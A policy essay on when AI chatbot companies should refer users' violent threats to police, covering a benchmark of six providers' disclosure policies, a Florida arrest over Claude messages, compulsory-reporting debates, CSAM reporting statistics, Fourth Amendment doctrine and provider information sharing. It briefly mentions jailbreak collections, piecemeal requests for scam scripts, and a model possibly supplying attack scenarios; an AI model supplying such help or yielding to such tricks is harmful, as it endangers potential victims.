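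The study starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and moving it to another setting needs a justification even if the information was never secret. The study traces a conversation through five stages: the chat itself, automated detection, human review, referral, and use by prosecutors or courts. Each stage needs its own justification, so a referral that was right because it prevented a shooting does not automatically make it right to prosecute someone for what they typed.

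The study drew its standards mainly from three sets of American rules: the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, the health privacy rules for averting a serious threat, and California's rules for psychotherapists. Its "required" criteria are indispensable, its "presumptive" criteria allow narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and its "recommended" criteria add protection but are not essential.

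| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| 3. Target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | Does a person decide, on facts in the conversation, using factors that the company has published? | Required |
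| 5. Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| 6. Minimisation | Does the company say what it passes on, and send only what is necessary? | Required |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure, and tell the user after the danger has passed? | Publication required; telling the user recommended |

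Cheon and colleagues apply these criteria to invented cases. They conclude that a provider should not refer someone who vents about wanting to kill "them" but has no means or preparation, and should refer someone who writes that they will hurt a named person tonight with a knife they have. A third person, who has bought a gun for an attack but has not set a date or place, falls between these cases. The study would allow a referral here if a human reviewer confirms both the intent and a realistic chance of carrying it out. This exception is sensible because a strict imminence rule would give careful planners the most protection from referral.

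Three evaluators then judged each company on every criterion except the seventh, which concerns the state. This produced 48 judgments, counting the two parts of the eighth criterion separately.

| Company | Stated grounds for disclosure | Who decides | What it may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; its privacy policy is much broader | Trained staff | Personal data, including use of the service |
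| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property; its terms reserve "sole discretion" | Not stated; good-faith belief | Prompts, replies, actions and other information |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated; good-faith belief | "Personal information" |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | Not stated; belief | "Limited information", which may include content |
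| Meta | Seven situations, from risk of death to fraud and breaches of its terms | Not stated; good-faith belief | "Information" |
| xAI | Rights and property; the personal safety of any person | Not stated | Prompts and replies |

OpenAI came out best of the six companies. It was the only one to limit referrals to physical danger and to imminent risks, to say that people decide whether to refer a case, and to describe the steps from detection to the police. It was also the only one to say it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. Only Microsoft suggested a limit on how much information it hands over. Google and xAI did not name the police as recipients. None of the six required an identifiable target, published the facts that decide a case, or promised to tell the user after a referral.

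OpenAI's lead depends on which of its documents takes precedence. Its April notice describes a narrow threshold for referrals, but its privacy policy, updated in September, still allows it to share data with governments to protect its property or when it finds a breach of its terms. Cheon and colleagues at first treated such broad clauses as the real scope. They then adopted a rule that a document specifically about referrals takes precedence, and judged seven of the 48 items again. Under the first reading, which they also report, no company had narrowed its referrals to physical danger or to imminent risks. OpenAI has not said which document prevails, so its users cannot know which threshold applies to them.

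All three evaluators also co-wrote the study. They all agreed on 41 of the 48 final judgments, but they were following the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were right. Some of the criteria, including mandatory human review, are the study's own proposals. The study also used a Microsoft question-and-answer page that covers the whole company and may not apply to its chatbot, Copilot. It did not examine the version of Grok inside the social network X.

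The study's most important limit is that it relies on public text, which may not match what companies do. Anthropic's documents do not mention human review before a referral, but according to the police report in a Florida case, a human team reviewed the case first. A company may also promise human review but have too few people to do it properly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

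Companies have reasons to keep their criteria vague, since they cannot foresee every danger and do not want users to stay just below a known threshold. Cheon and colleagues argue that companies should publish which facts count toward a referral, such as a target or a weapon, but keep the detection software secret. They also note that companies are already more specific about alerting people other than the police. If an adult ChatGPT user has named a trusted contact, OpenAI warns the user that it may notify that person about a risk of self-harm. A trained reviewer checks each notice, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour, and the contact receives no transcript. OpenAI could explain its police referrals in similar detail.

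Vague criteria for telling the police may also discourage people from seeking help. The evidence is indirect. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that people read fewer privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. A person with violent thoughts might likewise stop telling a chatbot about them, and the chatbot would then have no chance to suggest a crisis line.

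### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them, and the company contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She later said that she used AI like a diary, according to the sheriff.

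Court records show a felony charge filed on 30 September under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, where a defendant normally enters a plea, for 2 November.

The referral itself looks defensible by the standards Cheon and colleagues propose. The two messages named a target and mentioned a weapon, and people reviewed them. The user gave no date, so the case would fall under the narrow exception for concrete preparations.

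The criminal charge is harder to justify. Florida's statute covers a threat sent in a way that lets somebody else view it, so it would not cover a paper diary. Prosecutors can argue that it covers her messages because Anthropic's staff could read them, but that would mean the company's monitoring turned private writing into a crime. The defence may rely on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a person is guilty of making a threat only if they at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see it as one. Someone who thought she was writing in a diary may not have considered that anyone else would read it.

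Cheon and colleagues suggest requiring a judge's approval before a referred conversation can be used to punish the user for the conversation itself. The police could still act on it to prevent an attack, and could use it as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way. Reviewers would find it easier to decide whether to refer a conversation, knowing that a mistaken referral was less likely to end in a conviction for words alone. The requirement would not prevent armed officers from visiting an innocent person.

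### When the threat is against the provider

A user may threaten the provider itself, for example by telling a chatbot that they will burn down its maker's offices. The provider, as an employer, has to take this seriously, and a threat to kill its staff can meet the emergency exception just as a threat to a school can. But several of the usual limits on a referral are weaker in these cases.

The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, so it may not need to show that anyone is in physical danger. Cheon and colleagues left this exception out of their benchmark because it protects the provider's interests rather than people's safety, but many of the companies they studied have an equivalent clause in their policies. In Europe, the Court of Justice's objection in the Meta case is also weaker when a user threatens the provider,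 because protecting its own buildings and staff is plainly part of a company's business. The difficulty in the Florida case may also be smaller, because a user who types a threat against Anthropic into Claude is arguably sending it directly to the people threatened.

A provider may report too few threats against strangers to the police, because reporting takes effort and makes users trust it less, but too many threats against its own staff. When its staff are the likely victims, the provider both supplies the evidence and judges whether the threat is credible, and it has a record of everything the user has said to it. It could mistake an angry customer or a protester for an attacker, or be tempted to report someone who is only planning to sue or to leak documents.

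A provider can reduce this problem by applying the same published threshold to threats against itself as to threats against anyone else, and by having someone outside the threatened team make the decision. It could reserve the property exception for actual attacks on its property or systems, and publish a separate count of the referrals it makes on its own behalf. The person making the decision would have to be available at once in an emergency, so that the company could immediately report someone heading to its office with a gun.

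## Should reporting to the police be compulsory?

In the United States and Canada, a provider that believes a user is about to kill someone may generally tell the police, but no statute requires it to. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, politicians, lawyers and people who have handled such cases at technology companies have argued over whether reporting should be compulsory.

### Who should judge a threat?

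Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies report suspicious activity much as banks do, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times article. He thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. A police officer can find out whether a user owns a gun or has a history of violence, which a reviewer at OpenAI usually can't.

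Marple also sees a conflict of interest, because a company that reports a user may have to show the police what its own model said. In a conversation about a mass shooting, the model might have supplied useful scenarios. OpenAI says it is cautious about reporting because police visits can cause distress, but its motive would matter less if reporting were compulsory, since it would have to report either way.

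Voluntary rules also vary between companies and over time. Cheon and colleagues found that six large companies describe six different grounds for disclosure, and OpenAI loosened its threshold within a year. Whether the police hear about a threat therefore depends partly on which chatbot the person used and when they used it.

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab opposes a duty to report. He argues that AI companies differ from the banks and doctors that already have reporting duties in Canada, because AI companies would have to predict what someone will do from fragments of language. Professionals who assess threats look at a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons as well as their words. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police had much of that information, while OpenAI had only the chats.

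Marple could use the same facts to argue for a duty. If the police can tell whether a threat is real and the company can't, the company has a reason to pass it on. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, accepts part of this argument. He told the New York Times that companies are "not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard", and that they have an ethical obligation to act on threats they learn of. He still opposes a legal obligation, because he fears it would turn companies into agents of the state.

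Diab's better reply is that companies will report whenever they are in doubt if they are penalized for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly. The police would then have to gather the missing context for every ambiguous conversation. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told the New York Times that the police can do little with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable. Some people have suggested that an expert body could sort the reports first. Diab thinks this would reduce over-reporting but would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations.

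Geist's main concern in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* is also surveillance. He expects that a duty written for chatbots would spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. He would rather make companies publish their standards and then judge whether they followed those standards. If the published standards were too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones. He and Marple therefore object to a company setting its threshold alone and in secret.

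Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, thinks Bill C-34 goes too far even though it leaves reporting voluntary. He argues that software can't reliably find dangerous conversations without examining all of them, and that people who know they are being monitored will avoid sensitive subjects. He is right about the first point, but OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations without such a law. A reporting duty would add to this surveillance only if it led companies to look harder, keep more data or pass more of it on. Hannaford expects heavy penalties to have those effects.

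### An invented example

This invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a provider has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its detector flags 99 of them, but it also flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Staff review every flag and dismiss 99% of the false ones, but also 10% of the true ones. The provider then reports about 89 people who are planning an attack and 1,000 who are not.

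About one report in 12 is therefore correct. Before the flag and the review, the chance that any given user was planning an attack was one in ten million. Most police officers would want to know about a person with a one in 12 chance of being about to kill someone. A thousand mistaken reports a year, spread over many countries, would not overwhelm the police, though they would frighten some of the people wrongly reported.

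Now suppose that a new law punishes companies for failing to report. The provider could respond in several ways.

| Policy | True reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 89 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Lenient review: staff dismiss only 90% of false flags and lose 2% of true ones | 97 | 10,000 | 1 in 104 |
| No review: the provider reports every flag | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
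| More sensitive detector: it catches all 100 but wrongly flags one in 1,000, with the original review | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |

With lenient review, the police learn about eight more attackers and 9,000 more harmless people, or more than 1,100 harmless people for each extra attacker. Dropping review altogether finds two more attackers but produces 90,000 more false reports. The more sensitive detector is worse than lenient review because it produces as many false reports and finds fewer attackers.

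Some people would accept 1,100 needless police inquiries to find one person planning a school shooting. But the table assumes that the police handle every report equally well, which is unlikely if only one in 104 is correct. It also assumes that the law doesn't change what users type. If nine of the 100 attackers heard about the new law and stopped telling the chatbot about their plans, the lenient policy would find 88 of the 100, slightly fewer than the original policy found before the law.

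The assumption that a detector would catch 99 attackers in 100 is also optimistic. In the days before Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, he asked ChatGPT how much Tannerite, an explosive sold for target practice, he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. He also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information. Together the questions look alarming, at least in hindsight, but many people who ask about Tannerite are hobbyists. OpenAI found the conversation only after the police had named him. Marple says a chat is still easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more text, though he acknowledges that novelists, fantasists and researchers testing the chatbot can all look like attackers.

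Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would make about 800 a year, which is close to the total under the original policy in the example. But OpenAI hasn't said how many of its referrals were correct.

### What happened with child abuse images

American companies have had to report CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) for many years, so there is some evidence on how compulsory reporting works.

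The number of reports OpenAI makes has risen very fast. The three figures below come from TechStory, OpenAI's child safety report and OpenAI's transparency page, in that order.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold. A typical report covered three or four files in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the increase may come from a change in how OpenAI files its reports. OpenAI told Wired that it had expanded its capacity to review cases and that more of its products had begun to accept images. The duty to report images hardly changed in this period. The company may send several reports about one user or one file, and it counts follow-up reports,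 so the figures don't show how many offenders it found.

A company can comply with a reporting duty and still give the police very little they can use. Across all companies, the tip line received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. About 1.5 million were connected with generative AI. Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million of those after finding possible CSAM in training data, but none of Amazon's reports contained information about an offender or victim that the police could act on. More than a tenth of all the industry's reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. At some companies, including the AI companies xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI, more than half of reports had this problem, though NCMEC says that Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026.

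*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is a study of the tip line by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. The researchers interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and employees of online platforms, according to Newser. They found that the tip line leads to children being rescued and abusers being arrested. But the police struggle to tell which reports to investigate first (Stanford Internet Observatory, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*). Two reports can look the same at first, and only an investigation will show that one of the suspects is abusing a child at home. Some reports concern memes shared widely out of outrage or as a bad joke. The researchers recommended that platforms label these, which would be a fairly easy improvement.

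German figures give the best idea of how many reports concern no crime. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 180,287 tips from NCMEC in 2023, up from 55,635 in 2020. A Bundestag document gives the number of 2023 tips that were criminally relevant. A joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025) gives the total and the criminally relevant number for 2024.

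| Year | Tips from NCMEC | Criminally relevant in Germany | Share not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 50% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 48% |

The share was still about half in June 2026, when the BKA was receiving more than 500 tips a day (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament, called these tips false reports that intrude especially on the private lives of minors. That is a little too harsh about the companies' accuracy, because some tips may describe acts that are crimes in the United States but not in Germany. But a German whose legal family photo reaches the police has lost some privacy, whatever the reason for the tip.

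The relevant half of the tips doesn't lead to an equal number of prosecutions either. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president said it passed cases on to the state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024. One case can combine several tips, so the other 90,000 relevant tips weren't necessarily useless.

Much of this volume comes from scanning that no law requires. Until 3 April 2026, an EU exemption allowed companies to scan private messages for CSAM voluntarily. The BKA warned that tips would fall drastically if the exemption lapsed. Meister reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap continued to scan on other legal grounds after it lapsed. Tips to the BKA fell only slightly, and the BKA said it could not link the fall to the change in the law.

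It is much easier to decide whether to report CSAM than whether to report a threat of violence. A company can match an image against a list of known ones, and possessing the image is itself a crime, so the reviewer does not have to predict anything. Threats can't be matched against a list in this way, and writing one is often not a crime. If half of the CSAM tips that reach Germany concern no crime there, a duty to report threats would probably produce a larger share of harmless cases, unless companies reviewed them much more carefully. They could do so because there would be far fewer cases to review.

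Online enticement, in which an adult solicits sex from someone they believe to be a child, is a closer comparison, since companies often have to detect it from the words of a conversation. Congress made reporting it compulsory in 2024. NCMEC received 1.4 million such reports in 2025, 158% more than the year before, and attributes part of the increase to the new duty. More than 800 of the reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. The figures don't show how many of the rest were mistaken, and NCMEC thinks the similar surge in sex-trafficking reports gives a more realistic picture of that crime. Still, anyone drafting a duty to report threats should expect reports to rise quickly and should give the police enough staff to handle them.

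### The therapist's duty and Lior's proposal

The usual model for a duty on AI companies is *Tarasoff*, the 1976 Californian decision that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states in which therapists have a duty to warn or protect, 17 in which they may disclose a threat but don't have to, and four with neither rule. California changed its statute in 2013 from a duty to "warn and protect" to a duty to protect, which a therapist can meet by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

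Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts should impose a narrow version of this duty on AI companies. In a later article for The Conversation, Lior (2026) wrote that the duty would arise only when an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it, and that it could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. The company might meet the duty by restricting the account or, in extreme cases, by alerting the police or an emergency contact. A court would ask whether the company knew that someone was in danger and did enough about it, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product, which legal scholars disagree about.

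Lior thinks the duty is in one respect easier to justify for a company than for a therapist, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional promise of confidentiality, while a chatbot company has made no promise as strong. This is true legally, but many users may not see it that way. The woman arrested in Florida over her messages to Claude said she used AI like a diary. The argument would also be weaker if legislators gave chatbot conversations stronger protection.

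Lior raises most of the objections herself. Even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and a company's reviewers have less training. The patient in *Tarasoff* had identified his victim, but a chatbot user may threaten nobody in particular, so it is unclear to whom the company owes the duty. A broad duty might also encourage companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn anything they would have to act on, though she expects courts would not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

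That last answer is hard to reconcile with a duty that depends on human review. Lior discusses a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with the Gemini chatbot. The complaint says that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. If no employee looked at those flags, the narrow duty would not have applied, and Google would have been safer from liability than a company that had read them and made a bad decision. A court could close this gap by holding that a company must have someone review an account with so many serious flags. That duty would be wider than the one Lior starts from and would require some monitoring.

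### Did duty-to-warn laws lead to more homicides?

The best-known evidence against a therapist's duty to warn is *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards. American states adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide rates between states that introduced a mandatory duty and states that did not. After allowing for nationwide trends and lasting differences between states, he estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%.

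Edwards suggests that the laws damaged treatment. Patients who know their therapist may have to report them might hide violent thoughts or stay away from therapy, and therapists who fear a lawsuit might avoid dangerous patients. Fewer potential killers would then get help that could have stopped them.

There are reasons to doubt an effect this large. By most estimates, people with serious mental illness commit only a few percent of violent crimes, and many of them are not in treatment. For the laws to have raised all homicides by 5%, therapy must have been preventing a remarkable number of killings. States also didn't adopt the laws at random. Many acted in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack trade was driving up homicides in some states much more than in others, and a comparison of this kind can't fully separate the effect of the laws from that of the crack trade. A survey published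 in 1984 by Daniel Givelber and colleagues also found that many therapists outside California already believed that *Tarasoff* applied to them. If they were behaving as though they had the duty, a new law in their own state should have made less difference.

The study is still a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives. The concern about treatment is plausible even if the true effect is much smaller than 5%, or too small to measure. In the invented example, nine attackers out of 100 changing their behaviour was enough to cancel the benefit of a lower threshold.

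The finding may not carry over well to chatbots. Nobody has shown that talking to a chatbot prevents violence as therapy might, so society may lose less if dangerous users stop confiding in one. But chatbot users can move within minutes to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, whereas a patient who leaves a therapist may have no easy substitute. A duty to report would also discourage far more harmless people than dangerous ones from confiding, and a chatbot may be the first place where some of them admit they need help.

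### When a company searches on behalf of the state

Zadig's objection rests on the Fourth Amendment, under which the police normally need a warrant to search private messages. If a company counts as the state's agent because the state compelled it to search, searching everyone's conversations without a warrant would probably be unconstitutional. A court could then exclude the evidence from a trial, which might make it harder to convict the dangerous people the law was meant to catch.

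A private company's search can count as a government search even if the law does not compel it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed railways to test certain employees for drugs but did not require it. The Court treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

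*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied these ideas to the CSAM tip line. AOL's software found that one of four images attached to a man's email matched the fingerprint of a known illegal image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC, though a private nonprofit, was a government body or at least acted as the government's agent. Its analyst had searched further than AOL, without a warrant, by opening the email and the other three attachments. The man's conviction still stood because the courts later held that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

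Since then, appeals courts have disagreed about whether the police may open a file without a warrant when only software has examined it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), one court allowed an officer to look at images that Google's software had matched to known ones. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), which had very similar facts, another court ruled that the officer needed a warrant because no Google employee had opened the man's files. It overturned his conviction. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), a third court agreed with *Wilson* about the search but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

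The most useful case for this debate is *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). Yahoo and Facebook had investigated their own users and reported a man who was paying for the sexual abuse of children in the Philippines. He argued that the legal duty to report had turned the companies into government agents. The court disagreed because the law required the companies to report what they found but not to look for it, and they had their own business reasons for keeping such people off their services.

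On this reasoning, Congress could probably require AI companies to report threats they already know about, as long as it left them free not to scan. Zadig's objection is much stronger against a duty to monitor. A duty to act on what a company *should* have known falls between the two. The only safe way to comply is to scan, so a defendant could cite *Skinner* to argue that the state had in effect required the search.

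Losing evidence at trial is also a smaller problem when the aim is to prevent an attack. The police may enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside is in immediate danger, and that person has still been rescued even if a court later excludes a conversation from evidence. But if the police found a gun and a written plan only because of an unlawful search, the court might exclude those too, and the suspect could go free.

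Human review reduces this risk, which is another advantage of Lior's insistence on it. If an employee has already read a threatening message, an officer who reads it searches no further than the company did, so the disagreement between *Miller* and *Wilson* hardly matters. But if the employee reads two messages and the company sends the police a year of conversations, the unread messages could raise the problem in *Ackerman*. A statute could avoid this by limiting reports to messages that someone at the company had read, which would also protect the user's privacy.

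Canadian law raises a similar difficulty. Hannaford argues that referrals by chatbot companies could give the police conversations for which they would otherwise need a judge's approval. He points to Supreme Court of Canada decisions that the state can't avoid the limits on surveillance by using an intermediary, and that the police need a warrant for an internet subscriber's details even if the provider is willing to hand them over. This objection would be stronger against a compulsory duty than against Bill C-34, which lets the company decide whether to make a referral. However, Canadian courts exclude such evidence only if admitting it would bring the justice system into disrepute.

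California's AB 1988 would require providers to use software that searches users' conversations, but would leave reporting to the police voluntary. The CSAM law that the court upheld in *Rosenow* does the reverse, requiring reports but not searches. A defendant whose conversation reached the police under AB 1988 would have a reasonable argument that the state had ordered the search. Prosecutors could answer that the software exists to help people in a crisis, not to gather evidence.

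## What may providers tell one another about a banned user?

A banned user can open an account with another AI provider the same day, even if the first provider has reported them to the police. The second provider could refuse that person, or watch the account more closely, if the first shared what it knew. The first provider's freedom to share information depends largely on how much it reveals about the person.

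### From methods to names

The types of information below run from the least revealing to the most.

| What a provider shares | Example | What it helps to stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a method | Asking for a scam script one harmless-looking line at a time | The same trick, whoever tries it | The same person using a new trick |
| Technical indicator | An internet address that malicious software contacts | An operation that reuses its equipment | Anyone who changes equipment |
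| File fingerprint | The hash of a known illegal image | Copies of that file | New or altered files, and anything typed |
| Account identifier | An email address or phone number | Someone who signs up with the same details | Someone who signs up with new ones |
| Named person | A name and date of birth from a passport | Someone who returns under any account, if the provider checks identity | Someone with borrowed or forged documents |

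Providers can freely share descriptions of misuse methods because the descriptions don't identify anyone. But a person who tells a chatbot about a planned attack may use no special method, so the provider would have little to share except information about that person.

The order is approximate. An internet address can point to one household or to a whole university, and blocking a university's address would affect everyone there. Hashing an email address before sharing it hides less than it seems to, because any company with the same address in its records can compute the same hash and find the user. The harm to the user also depends on the reason attached to the identifier, since "closed for spam" is much less damaging than "closed for planning a shooting".

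### What AI companies share now

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The second category concerns people who try to break into a model or manipulate it. It includes "potential threat actors", so members can exchange information about particular people or groups. But someone who uses a chatbot to run romance scams or threaten a school would usually fall outside all three categories.

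The narrow scope is deliberate, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. These include improving systems that detect misuse, but not refusing to serve a particular customer. A member could presumably use a shared indicator to find an account and then judge that account under its own rules.

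Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's update *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the exchange concerns users. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies.

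Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, gives competitors an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Anthropic found Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to a bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which might not look suspicious on its own. If the same network also used OpenAI's and Google's models, the three companies would have a better chance of recognising it together.

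Accounts differ on how far providers cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing detection methods and information about breaches of their terms through the Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all, according to testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Meserole is the better source on what his members discuss, but both accounts could be true if the companies share detection methods without planning a joint response.

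Companies also publish reports on misuse they have found. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) cites reports from Google and Anthropic that describe malicious software that called on an AI model to write parts of its code as it ran, and unskilled criminals who sold ransomware written with AI. Small providers outside the Forum can learn from these reports. Criminals can read them too, so an internet address in a public report may soon be useless.

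### Lantern and its rule against automatic action

Companies that fight child abuse share much more about individual accounts. Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, lets companies exchange "signals" about the sexual exploitation of children. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* says that 31 companies had enrolled by the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. Of the 983,602 signals they shared that year, most were web addresses or file hashes, and only 6,941, fewer than one in 100, were pieces of account information.

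Even a few account signals can help another company find linked accounts. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse material and seemed to be paying for access to children. Block, a payments company, used them to find 18 linked Cash App accounts, which it closed and reported to the authorities. According to the Coalition, connecting the payments to child abuse would have been hard without Meta's signals.

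A Lantern signal alone does not justify closing an account. Each company that receives one must investigate for itself, and may act only if it finds a breach of its own policies. Before a company shares a signal, someone there must review the case, and the signal must be lawful to share, necessary and proportionate. Only the companies directly concerned receive signals about children who abuse other children.

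Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern (another page of the same report gives 31,485). The figure for 2024 was 102,082, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Reporting results is voluntary and companies' counting methods change, so the fall doesn't show that Lantern became less useful. The Coalition also says that companies have been sharing less account information. Neither figure shows how many of the actions were justified. Companies withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025, some because their storage period had ended, and the Coalition doesn't record which were mistakes.

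The programme also tries to keep governments out of its database. According to BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, members agree not to accept signals directly from governments and to disclose within 14 days any government attempt to gain access. This should make it harder for a defendant to argue that the companies were searching on the state's behalf.

New legal duties could undermine the rule on independent review. BSR warned that companies might feel pressure to act on every signal, and might start doing so automatically. Courts could create that pressure by holding providers responsible for dangers they knew about, since a provider that received a warning and left the account open would have trouble claiming ignorance.

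Lantern has only begun to cover AI. Its 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025 all came from social media companies, and most were links to apps that make fake nudes. The Coalition planned to bring in more AI service providers in 2026.

AI providers don't appear to have a shared blocklist, meaning a list of people, accounts or companies that every member refuses to serve. The Forum's descriptions of its agreement don't mention one, and Lantern's rules forbid members to treat its signals as one. Two providers could still exchange lists without the public knowing. Other industries have gone further. Some banks share databases of suspected fraudsters, and American telephone companies must refuse calls from carriers missing from a federal register.

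### One wrong ban, five closed accounts

An invented example shows what a blocklist could do to people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose there are five AI providers, and each wrongly bans one user in 10,000. One of them has 100 million users, so it wrongly bans 10,000 people. For simplicity, suppose those 10,000 people all use the other four services too.

If the other providers automatically copy every ban, each of these 10,000 people loses all five services instead of one.

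Now suppose each of the other four providers reviews each case before acting, and its reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes. Each provider would then wrongly ban 1,000 of the 10,000.

| Arrangement | Accounts wrongly closed | People who lose all five services |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10,000 | Almost none |
| Automatic sharing | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Review, with unrelated mistakes | 14,000 | About 1 |
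| Review, with identical mistakes | 14,000 | 1,000 |

The last two rows differ because reviewers may or may not make the same mistakes. If all four read the same misleading extract from a conversation, they will tend to reach the same wrong answer. Reviewers who check the person's activity on their own services are more likely to disagree with the first provider when it is wrong.

The example so far includes only one provider's mistakes. If all five have the same 100 million users and share their bans automatically, about 50,000 harmless users, or one in 2,000, would be shut out of every service, even though no provider had become less careful.

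Review is slower, however, than an automatic ban, which can take effect everywhere within seconds. A fraudster whose case waits a day for a reviewer can use four other services in the meantime. Reviewers will also clear some people who are dangerous. A new account gives them little to review, which is a serious problem when the aim is to catch people who have just moved from another provider. A company that follows Lantern's rule may have to let such a person in and wait for them to do something wrong.

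Providers also couldn't review every ban. If Anthropic had sent another provider all 11.4 million of its bans from the first half of 2026, and each took ten minutes to review, the other provider would have needed about 2,000 full-time reviewers. The work would be less because many of the banned users would have had no account there, but providers would still have to share only serious cases if people were to review them properly.

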